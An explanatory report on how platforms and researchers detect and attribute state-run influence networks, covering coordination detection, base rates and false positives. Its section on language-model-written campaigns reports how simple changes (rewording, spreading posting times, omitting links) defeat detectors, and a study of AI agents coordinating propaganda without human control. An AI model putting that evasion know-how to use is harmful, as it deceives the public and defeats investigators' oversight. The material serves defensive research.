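# When a classifier flags a network as state-run: the evidence, explanation and appeal required before anyone acts

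## What is being claimed when a network is flagged as state-run?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. On social media it usually means a network of accounts that pose as unconnected members of the public. Platforms, AI companies, researchers and governments look for such networks with software that picks out accounts behaving more alike than independent users would, a technique researchers call coordination detection. When the software flags an account or network as suspect, that is a reason to investigate, and investigators may find an influence operation, a fan club or nothing significant.

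News reports describe some of these networks as the work of a foreign state. This is an attribution, a claim that a named person, organisation or state is responsible. The platform may also carry out a takedown, which means removing the whole network, often with a public report. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such reports since 2017. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company has broken up hundreds of networks from 81 countries, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. These figures count networks by where they came from, not by who gave the orders.

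### Five claims in one phrase

Anyone who calls a network state-run makes five claims: the accounts act alike, they do so by arrangement, they hide who they are, someone operates them from a certain country, and a state directs them. Only the last makes a network state-run, because a network can operate from a state's territory or agree with its views without the state directing it.

Suppose that on eleven evenings in one month, fifty accounts post the same link, an article attacking a planned gas terminal, within two minutes of one another. They are acting alike, but perhaps only because their owners all follow the same local newspaper, which sends its alert at seven o'clock. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 studies, gives the similar example of sports fans who rally behind a team without having agreed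 on a plan.

Suppose instead that a residents' association arranges it, emailing the link to its members each afternoon and asking them to post at seven, and fifty of them do, under their own names. That is campaigning, and animal rights groups work the same way. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) describes how instructions go out on a mailing list and supporters flood the chosen page. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which left rows of empty seats. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts.

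If the fifty accounts had invented names and stolen photographs, and one consultant ran them all, he would be hiding his identity, but he might still be a local man working for a local party. Gleicher's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Spain* reports that Facebook removed 65 accounts on its own platform and 35 on Instagram that used false identities to amplify political posts, and found links to people associated with the Partido Popular, a Spanish party. Hiding can also be harmless, as when people who took part in the Arab Spring concealed their names to escape surveillance.

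If the consultant worked in another country whose government wanted the terminal stopped, the accounts would be fake, foreign and useful to a state. Even so, the consultant might simply be running a business, and it could be that no official there had heard of the accounts. Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* describes a dozen or so fictitious Russian-language news brands, which the company traced to people from Russia and Moldova working out of Transnistria, Moldova's breakaway region. They included the people behind a service offering fake likes and followers, and Meta did not say that a state was behind the network.

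A state can also be behind a network run from another country, because it can hire people there. In 2026 Meta removed a network that was run from France and Spain and aimed at France and seven African countries. Meta found links to foreign freelancers "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals", but did not mention the Russian government.

When a contractor runs a network, it can be hard to tell whether a state directed it. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tied a network to a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial-level government clients. That is much more specific than a location. On that description, though, whether the state directed the campaign depends on whether one of those clients ordered it, which a list of the firm's customers cannot show. DiResta, who spent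 years checking platforms' attributions at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, writes that login and device records could give Twitter confidence that a network was operating from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the government directed it.

Public debate tends to skip these distinctions. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Within a day, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in communities around the German party AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online communities, traced the claim to a chart of traffic from Yandex's web crawler. The chart did not count social media accounts. Graphika counted 40,365 posts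 in AfD-related communities on the Sunday in question, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. That count had recently swung by as much as 38 per cent. If the accounts had gone quiet, that would have been some evidence about where they ran, but none about who directed them.

### How Meta came to define the category by conduct

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, initially defined these operations by who carried them out. In April 2017 *Information Operations and Facebook*, by three members of its staff (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), defined "information operations", as quoted by Rappler, as actions by "organized actors (governments or non-state actors)" to distort political sentiment. That September Facebook (2017) disclosed that about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages had bought some 3,000 advertisements for about $100,000. It judged them "affiliated with one another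 and likely operated out of Russia", which is not a claim that a state directed them.

On 31 July 2018, Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018), which announced the removal of eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for violating a ban on it. In October, Meta's *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (2018) defined the term as people or organisations creating networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A year later, the company added that fake accounts must be central to the operation.

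The claim is about conduct because the wrong lies in deceiving people about who is speaking. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, argued that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if authentic people had posted it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports that Facebook also concluded content "isn't a reliable signal", because operators recycle genuine posts and real people unwittingly share memes that operators made. A rule about content would therefore catch those people too. Meta's post on Moldova says that sharing an operation's links is not enough, without corroborating evidence, to attribute an account to that operation.

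A rule based on conduct still requires judgement. The legal scholar douek (2020), in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?*, objected that deciding what counts as coordinated or inauthentic is "far from a value-free judgment call", since both are matters of degree. Later evidence supports her. When Rogers and Righetti searched Facebook for accounts that shared the same links almost simultaneously, they found an influence operation and ordinary media groups with nearly the same pattern. They could not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination until they looked at who the actors were. Investigators therefore still have to consider the actor, which the conduct rule was meant to avoid.

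Francois, in a paper on the website of the US House science committee's Democrats, divides disinformation into actors, behaviour and content. She observes that the technology industry concentrated on behaviour while American public debate was mostly about actors, as in "who is a Russian troll online?" When a company announces a finding about behaviour, readers may therefore take it as a claim about who is responsible.

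Meta has repeatedly revised its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, whose page includes a log of the changes. The policy once had a category called Government Interference, for operations attributable to a government actor, but the current text does not. It still has Foreign Interference, which requires only that the operators be in a different country from their audience. The current definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires false identities at the centre of the operation and adversarial methods of evading detection or appearing authentic. It no longer requires that the operation mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta now adds any claim about a state case by case, as it did in 2026 when it attributed two campaigns to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government.

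### Who raises a flag, and who acts on it

Platforms raise most of the flags that lead to takedowns, because they hold the login, device and payment records. AI companies see the accounts that use their models to write the posts. Platforms and AI companies also trade leads. For example, Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Meta passed its findings on a Russian network to OpenAI, which investigated independently and removed the same network from its products.

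Academic and commercial analysts work mostly from public posts. Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*, published days before the 2026 US midterms, described an X account as "likely Spamouflage-linked". Spamouflage is a long-running pro-China propaganda network. One clue was full-width punctuation, which suggests someone typing English on a Chinese-language keyboard. That is evidence about the typist's language, but people in Taipei and Vancouver use such keyboards too. The account's biography is better evidence, because it pointed readers to a removed account that Graphika had already linked to Spamouflage.

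Government units send tips, and how they do so is disputed. In 2020 the US State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project, which thought nine worth passing to platforms. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, calls this "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that no tip contained a request for censorship and that the platforms made their own decisions. Governments also act directly. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts in what it called a Russian government-operated bot farm.

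The actions that can follow a flag run from the barely noticeable to the historic.

| Action | Who usually takes it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Platform, analyst or government unit | Some privacy; the account holder rarely knows |
| Label | Platform | A public mark of suspicion on the account |
| Reduce reach | Platform | Part of the audience, often without notice |
| Suspend | Platform | The account, its contacts and its archive |
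| Name a state in public | Platform, analyst or government | The reputation of anyone tied to the network, and perhaps a diplomatic quarrel |
| Block by order | Government, regulator or court | Access to a site or service for everyone in the territory |
| Sanction | Government or group of governments | Use of one's money, and freedom to travel |
| Annul an election | Usually a constitutional court | Every vote cast |

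Suspension is the usual consequence. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reported that before the midterms X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia. Annulling an election is very rare, though Romania's Constitutional Court did so in December 2024. Calling a campaign foreign can itself make the penalty heavier. Under the rules that Gleicher set out for Facebook in 2019, lesser deceptions might bring a warning or down-ranking. For a domestic campaign built on fake accounts, Facebook removed every account directly involved, including authentic ones. For a foreign or government campaign, it also removed everything else on the platform that belonged to the people and organisations behind it.

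### Terms for error and proof

A false positive is a genuine account or network that a detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all accounts examined that are what the detector looks for. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are flagged correctly. Suppose a platform scans a million accounts and 500 of them belong to influence operations. The base rate is then 0.05 per cent. If the detector flags 1,000 accounts and 400 of them belong to influence operations, precision is 40 per cent and the other 600 are false positives.

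All of these figures depend on which claim is being tested. The residents' association's fifty accounts are correct hits for a detector of arranged posting but false positives for a detector of state-run networks.

Analysts usually rate their confidence in an attribution as low, moderate or high. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Lawyers use a standard of proof, which sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may act on it. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts rather than a hunch, and typically justifies only further investigation. The balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, requires that the claim be more likely true than not, and it applies in most civil cases. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable, and American courts require it before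 ending a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Acting on a flagged network raises three questions. The first is how confident a decision-maker should be, and in which of the five claims, before taking each action in the table. The second is what explanation the flagged people and the public must get, given that some of the evidence would help the next operator avoid detection. The third is who can reverse the decision on appeal, how quickly, and after seeing how much of the evidence. The answers affect one another. A low threshold is easier to defend when a mistake takes a day to undo, and the chair of the residents' association cannot rebut an accusation until she knows whether it concerns her mailing list or a foreign government.

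## How do detection systems produce a flag, and what does it show?

Coordination detection tests the first of the five claims, that the accounts act alike. The traditional approach, as described in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025), assumes that people who do not know each other overlap only a little in what they post and when, so two accounts with far more in common are probably not independent. The assumption is sensible, but strangers who read the same newspaper or belong to the same campaign often overlap more than that.

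### From posts to clusters

An analyst first chooses a trace, a kind of action that accounts can have in common. Pantè and colleagues used five: reposting the same tweets, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, reposting the same account's tweets within ten seconds of their appearing, and writing similar text.

The software then turns each account into a vector, a list with one number for every item that anyone shared. The usual weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies how many times the account shared the item by the logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that shared it. Rare items therefore count for more. Two people who both repost an obscure blog are more likely to know each other than two who both repost the news of a prime minister's resignation.

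Suppose there are 1,000 accounts in the town near the planned gas terminal. Ana and Ben belong to the residents' association, and Carla does not. The three reposted four posts between them.

| Post | Accounts that reposted it | Weight | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National broadcaster's report on the terminal | 500 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Association's call for objections | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
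| Association's photograph of the site | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Football result | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Here it runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions. The calculation multiplies two columns row by row, adds up the products, and divides the total by the two vectors' lengths multiplied together. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Ana and Ben, the products add up to 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Ana's length is √(0.3² + 2² + 2²) = 2.84 and Ben's is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3, so their similarity is 8 ÷ (2.84 × 3) = 0.94. Ana and Carla have only the broadcaster's report in common and score 0.03. Ben and Carla have the football result in common and score 0.32.

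Without weighting, the three scores would have been 0.67, 0.41 and 0.41. The weighting makes Ana and Ben score as more similar because hardly anyone else reposts the association's material.

The software then draws a network in which each account is a point and each score is a link between two points. The analyst removes the weak links and looks for clusters, which are groups of accounts linked more densely to each other than to the rest of the network. In this town, the strongest link joins two neighbours who are campaigning openly under their own names.

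### What the analyst decides

The cut-off for dropping weak links is a choice. At 0.9 only the link between Ana and Ben remains, and at 0.95 no links remain. At 0.3 the link between Ben and Carla remains too, which puts Ana and Carla in the same cluster even though that pair scored 0.03.

Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, set their cut-off by rank. They collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.18 million accounts from the month before the British general election of December 2019, and compared the accounts by their reposts. They kept the top 1 per cent of links between accounts and called the accounts they joined "coordinated". Earlier researchers had done the same, and the rule is convenient because nobody has to decide how similar two accounts must be to count as coordinated. But every collection has a top 1 per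 cent, so the rule would also find coordinated accounts among people discussing gardening in a month when nobody had arranged anything.

What a detection system finds also depends on which traces it uses. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining traces on two collections of tweets. Using a single trace could miss clusters that other traces revealed, while merging all the traces into one network lost some of the structure. Requiring accounts to match on every trace leaves only the most tightly linked ones. They also found it hard to identify in advance which trace would be the most informative, so finding no coordination in one trace does not show that there was none.

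The choice of time window also affects which channels are flagged. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast to subscribers, during the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. One forwarded message in ten appeared within about two minutes of the original. Channels that relay war news are that fast anyway, so a two-minute window would catch many of them. Before *TeleTwin* divided the number of matches by how much each channel posted, it ranked large ordinary channels as more suspicious than the fake campaigns the researchers had planted in the data, because news outlets covering the same events publish many similar posts.

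### What a control group changes

Whether a score is unusual depends on the baseline. Researchers studying whether governments run influence operations together have disagreed about which baseline to use.

From 2018, Twitter (now X) published archives of accounts it had attributed to states. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied 23 of these operations, which included 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. They looked for accounts from one country's operation that reposted, quoted, mentioned or replied to accounts from another's. They found such contacts among thirteen states, counting Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one, and inferred that the states were deliberately cooperating.

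In ten of the thirteen states, contacts across borders followed a substantially different timetable from contacts within the state's own operation, which suggested a separate project. In seven of the eleven states with enough data, cross-border contacts drew more likes on average. The study also examined two pairs of states closely. Between Cuba and Venezuela, it counted 6,469 contacts involving 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to named teams with their own hashtags, emojis and self-declared leaders. Between Russia and Iran, almost all the contacts were Iranian accounts reposting Russian ones, including a Russian account that posed as one run by Tennessee Republicans.

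The weak point is that Wang and colleagues assumed, as they openly stated, that every contact between two flagged accounts was coordinated. They could therefore measure how much contact there was, but not whether it amounted to cooperation. The thirteen states' totals add up to only about 36,000 cross-border contacts, roughly three for every 10,000 tweets. Some of these contacts also have more ordinary explanations. An Iranian operator posing as an American conservative might well repost a popular conservative account without knowing that Russians ran it. Wang and colleagues noted that Iran may have been a passive party when Cuban and Venezuelan accounts reposted its Spanish-language news outlet.

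Pantè and colleagues revisited the question with a control group. For 26 campaigns from 16 countries, they had data on ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics in the same period. For Russia, for example, they had 80,108 control accounts and 3,918 operation accounts. This let them test whether accounts from two states' operations were more closely linked to each other than ordinary users were.

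For reposts and replies, Pantè and colleagues gave each account a suspiciousness score. It multiplies the share of the account's activity that went to the other state's accounts by the share of the other state's posts that the account responded to. An account that makes ten reposts, five of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An account that makes 1,000 reposts, five of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, scores 0.005 × 0.0005 = 0.0000025. The first score is ten thousand times higher, although both accounts reposted the campaign five times. For the five similarity traces, they used the strength of the links between accounts.

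They then applied the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether the operation accounts tend to rank above the controls. They ran 197 tests across all pairs of states and all traces, and none was significant. Among the nine pairings that looked potentially coordinated, the lowest p-value was 0.39, for Armenia and Russia, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39 per cent of the time. The Egyptian-Emirati operation and Qatar's had seemed somewhat related in the raw totals, but the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. Twitter had described the Egyptian-Emirati operation as largely aimed against Qatar, so the contact could just as well have been hostile.

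Pantè and colleagues make the stronger case, though they have not shown that states never cooperate. Their control data omit six of Wang and colleagues' thirteen states, including Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. They chose control accounts by hashtag, which they admit can capture conversations that are too broad or too narrow. A test on whole sets of scores could also miss a few dozen accounts working together. Still, their data include Cuba and Venezuela, and that pair is not on the list of nine.

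The same comparison is worth making for any flag. If fifty accounts post a link to a newspaper article within two minutes of one another, that is weak evidence of coordination until someone has counted how many of the paper's ordinary readers did the same.

### Alike, but not necessarily fake

A control group can show that accounts act more alike than bystanders do. Whether the accounts are lying about who they are is a separate question, on which the research is much weaker. In their review of the field, Cinelli and colleagues report good results in detecting coordination but only limited results in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

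This is not surprising, because Ana's vector records what she reposted and contains nothing that shows whether she exists. A control group does not help much, because it consists mostly of people who have not organised. Organised activists will stand out from it just as a troll farm does. So will football fans and the volunteers, mentioned in a 2024 survey by Mannocci and colleagues, who coordinate to collect and share information after a disaster. Some groups converge without any arrangement. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades as examples.

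According to Cinelli and colleagues, some researchers deal with the problem by treating exceptional levels of coordination as always malicious. Others combine coordination with a measure of how much propaganda a cluster spreads. This can identify clusters that may do harm, but a residents' association can spread propaganda sincerely. A bot score, which estimates whether software runs an account, is not enough either, because the studies that Cinelli and colleagues cite found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. The analyst has to look at who the people are, as Rogers and Righetti did.

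The method also misses deception that is not coordinated. One person running one fake account has nobody to resemble.

### Learning from past takedowns

Another approach is to train a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. In this field, the examples are usually accounts that a platform removed as part of an influence operation and control accounts that it did not. Researchers describe each account by a set of features, the program learns which combinations go with which label, and the researchers test it on accounts they held back. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of the real operation accounts that the detector catches) and has a maximum of 1.

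Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and marks for pauses. They cut the strings at long pauses and measured how much each burst of activity differed from the one before. On 32 campaigns from Twitter's archives, tested against equal numbers of control accounts, their classifier averaged 0.88. Detectors that used only one signal averaged 0.76 for synchronised activity, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared reposts. The shared-repost detector scored 0.98 on a Spanish campaign, beating the classifier, but zero on nine others, so one method may completely miss a network that another easily detects.

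Campaigns that employ people are harder to tell apart from the public. In one Venezuelan and one Ugandan campaign, Ariyarathne and colleagues found that the posting habits of the operation accounts changed over time in much the same way as those of the controls, which they connect with the use of human operators. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation behind many fake American personas. Its classifier ignored what the accounts wrote and used only the sequence of their actions. It reached an F1 of 0.949, and still reached 0.914 with just three actions per account, because these accounts tended to open several threads at once, while newcomers usually begin by replying. But 18 of the 99 behaved much more like ordinary users.

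Scores like these come from tests on operations that the classifier already knew. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained detectors on one state's accounts and tested them on another's. The average F1 fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.52–0.55, even though nobody in the archives was trying to evade these detectors. Training a detector against simulated operators that learned to evade it raised the score on unseen states, the one most relevant to a newly discovered network, to 0.81. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) proposes looking for unusual accounts without using labels. This avoids the dependence on old cases but brings back the problem of flagging unusual people who have done nothing wrong.

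In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a detector can recognise a particular operation. They trained models on the timing and type of actions in four operations on Twitter, then applied them to Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit. The models ranked an Agency account above an ordinary one 90 to 94 per cent of the time. The signal that carried over to Reddit was mostly the time of day, and a second operation kept the same working hours. The models separated every operation from ordinary users, but did not consistently rank the operation they were trained on above the others. A high score therefore shows that an account is unlike those of ordinary users, but is poor evidence of who runs it.

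All of this work depends on the platforms' labels. *ALETHEIA* (2025), a detector that combines network and language features, takes the lists of accounts released by platforms as ground truth, as do most of the others. Suppose a platform removes 100 accounts as one network, and 20 of them belong to members of the residents' association who posted at seven because a newsletter asked them to. A classifier trained on that list will learn to treat posting at seven as a sign of an influence operation. If it flags all 100 accounts and no others, its F1 is a perfect 1, although a fifth of its flags are wrong. The test cannot reveal the mistake because it uses the same labels, so the score measures agreement with the platform.

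The classifier also reproduces the platform's failures to detect an operation. The control group usually consists of accounts that the platform did not identify, so a missed operation may be labelled innocent, which trains the classifier to treat its behaviour as normal. If the platform then uses the classifier to decide which accounts its investigators examine, next year's labels will have the same gaps. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe takedown labels as incomplete and "biased towards what platforms already detect". Tian and Rizoiu found a related effect in simulations, where operators trained to seek engagement became easier to catch because they adopted the fast, emotional reposting typical of archived campaigns.

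### Language models as investigators

Some researchers now give the investigation to a language model. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, had one model work through 15 rounds. In the first, it surveys the data without looking for anything suspicious. In each later round, it picks a technique from DISARM, an open catalogue of manipulation tactics, and predicts what traces that technique would leave. For flooding a discussion with comments, one prediction was that hourly counts would be more than three standard deviations above the average. The model then writes and runs database queries and uses the results to choose its next hypothesis. At the end, it breaks its findings into small claims, which software checks against labelled data before people review them.

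One of the two test collections came from 88 Telegram channels around Moldova's 2025 election. Human analysts had already verified 584 bots among its 30,297 accounts, and the model found more than 30 that they had missed, a useful addition of about 5 per cent. The other collection, which covered Chinese attacks on the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, was an easier test because 617 of its 774 accounts belonged to the operation. Flagging every account would have been right about 80 per cent of the time.

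The automatic check needs labels, which exist only for networks that someone has already investigated, so a new network can be checked only by human review. Tseng and colleagues want to keep that review, writing that full automation is "neither desirable nor feasible" for work that involves judging intent and cultural cues. Their design also requires the model to tie each conclusion to a named technique and a query. This is an advantage because another analyst can rerun the query, which makes the explanation much more useful than a fluent one without it.

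Google has gone further in automating the detection of mass-produced AI videos. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents examine how channels relate, how they behave and what they post, and a "root agent" then delivers "a final verdict". The paper reports that this takes less time than workflows with a human in the loop. Another Google system, described in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, led to the removal of 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months and halved human reviews. But removing a spam channel requires no claim about who is behind it, so these results are a poor guide to how reliably a model can judge whether a state is involved.

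### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Most of these traces date from a time when operators had to copy and paste. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested what happens when a language model writes every message. They invented rumours, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys, and had a model create groups of 5 to 20 Telegram channels to spread them. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and included ten ordinary posts a day as cover. They then added these channels to their real data, without posting anything online, and measured how well standard detectors ranked the fake channels above the real ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

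| Detector looks for | Score when the campaign is careless | Score after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect, when channels copy and paste | 0.36 to 0.53, when each channel rewords the message |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95 to 0.97, when all post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54, when posts spread over six hours |
| The same link | Perfect, when posts carry the link | No use, when they leave it out |

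An operator with a language model can make each change with almost no effort. Comparing meanings worked better than comparing words. Software that places posts with similar meanings close together, even across languages, scored 1.00 against every campaign that pushed its story four times a day per channel, including those written half in Russian and half in English. When the campaigns slowed to one vague rumour per channel per day, it still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others were mostly real channels that happen to post similar things, such as news aggregators, and the errors fell unevenly across political communities.

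These campaigns were synthetic and had two weeks of history. Real operators may be clumsier, or may use accounts they have built up for years. AI-written text also does not hide careless behavior. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their methods on 1,140 accounts from a botnet that used ChatGPT to write its posts. The accounts kept amplifying one another, and the simple shared-repost detector scored 0.99. Operators who want an audience have a reason to amplify, which leaves a trace. Tian and Rizoiu's simulations suggest that this helps detection only partly, because operators that learned to attract engagement before learning to evade detection kept most of their advantage.

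Amplification may not need a person to arrange it. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that simple AI agents could coordinate and push shared narratives without human control. Luca Luceri, one of the University of Southern California researchers, who also worked on the control-group study with Pantè, expects such campaigns to be much harder to detect. They would also complicate the second of the five claims, that accounts act by arrangement, because there might be no instructions for an investigator to find.

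Detection may get harder still as genuine users let language models write for them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed in this simulation, because the ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do. Some of them also repeated the planted rumours in their own words. In each of two runs, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, including 11 whose only link to the campaign was that they had picked up its rumours.

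## How often is a flag wrong?

Whether 65 wrongly flagged channels is a lot depends on how many campaign channels the detector correctly flagged. If it caught 650, about nine in ten flags would be right, but if it caught six, fewer than one in ten would be. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it depends on both how rare the target is and how good the detector is.

### When the target is rare

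Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 20,000 of them state-run, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the state-run accounts and 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones.

| | State-run | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 99,980 | 117,980 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 99,880,020 | 99,882,020 |
| Total | 20,000 | 99,980,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 117,980 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent. The detector's maker could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 99.9 per cent of all accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged any account would be right 99.98 per cent of the time.

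Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Before any flag, the odds that an account is state-run are 20,000 to 99,980,000, or 1 to 4,999. The detector flags 90 per cent of state-run accounts and 0.1 per cent of genuine ones, so a flag is 900 times likelier for a state-run account. The rule multiplies the initial odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, to give odds of 900 to 4,999. That is a probability of 900 ÷ 5,899, or 15 per cent. The flag is strong evidence, but the probability was only 0.02 per cent before it.

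For half its flags to be correct, this detector would have to wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 5,500, instead of one in 1,000. It may be easier to change which accounts the platform examines. Suppose a million accounts are discussing the gas terminal and states run 2,000 of them. The same detector would then make 1,800 correct flags and 998 wrong ones, a precision of 64 per cent. A good tip helps because it raises the base rate among the accounts examined.

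The base rate also depends on whether a flag is meant to show that an account is fake or that it is state-run. In a report for the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily users in late 2025. If 5 million of the 100 million accounts were fake, a detector of fakes with the same two rates would make 4.5 million correct flags and 95,000 wrong ones, a precision of 98 per cent. Detectors with the same error rates can therefore be reliable enough to identify fake accounts but far too unreliable to identify state-run ones without other evidence.

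### What a second signal adds

Suppose investigators then look for a second signal that appears in half of state-run accounts and 1 per cent of genuine ones. If it is independent of the first signal, it will appear in 9,000 of the 18,000 correct flags and about 1,000 of the 99,980 wrong ones. Of the accounts that show both signals, 90 per cent will be state-run.

Now suppose the first detector looks for shared reposts and the second sign is a shared hashtag. Members of the residents' association who repost the same call for objections will often use its hashtag too. If 10 per cent of the wrongly flagged accounts show the second sign, the ratio falls from 50 to 5, about 10,000 genuine accounts pass both tests, and precision is 47 per cent. If half of the wrongly flagged accounts show it, the ratio is 1 and precision stays at 15 per cent.

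An analyst needs to know how common the second sign is among the genuine accounts that the first detector has already flagged. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 50 when the true ratio is 5 counts some of the evidence twice. The same error occurs when two research groups name a network and their findings are treated as independent, though both started from one platform's list. A payment record would usually add more than another measure of similar posting, because an innocent explanation for similar posts, such as support for the same cause, does not explain a shared credit card.

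In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimated how similar accounts would look by chance. They simulated accounts that picked items at random, keeping each account as active and each item as popular as in the real data. In the data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced a score that high in less than 1% of simulations for the pair that posted little, but in more than 90% for the pair that posted a lot. Two unconnected accounts that each use hashtags 500 times typically score above 0.9, so a fixed similarity cut-off tends to flag people who post a lot.

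Silva and colleagues then multiplied the chance probabilities for reposts, hashtags and links. Three independent signals that each have a one-in-100 probability have a joint probability of one in a million, but the researchers say their signals are not independent. Multiplying still ranked accounts somewhat better than using the strongest signal alone. The product is therefore a reasonable guide to which accounts to examine first, but it is not the probability that an account is innocent.

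### Botometer and its critics

The best-documented dispute about wrong flags concerns Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that rated Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 by how much they behaved like bots. Hundreds of academic papers mentioned it, and many used it to count bots in political debates. Botometer was built to detect bots rather than state-run accounts, but the share of flags that are wrong is calculated the same way for both.

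In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts came from five datasets in English and German. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots openly described themselves as bots, so these should have been easy cases. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the data so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, the share Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study.

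Of the accounts Botometer flagged, 41 per cent were human, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots. In the set that combined German politicians with bots, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human. The overall figures imply that Botometer flagged about 2.5 per cent of humans, 25 times the rate in the worked case above. They depend on the estimate that 15 per cent of accounts are bots, which came from an earlier version of Botometer. If the true share was 5 per cent, only about 30 per cent of the flags would have been correct.

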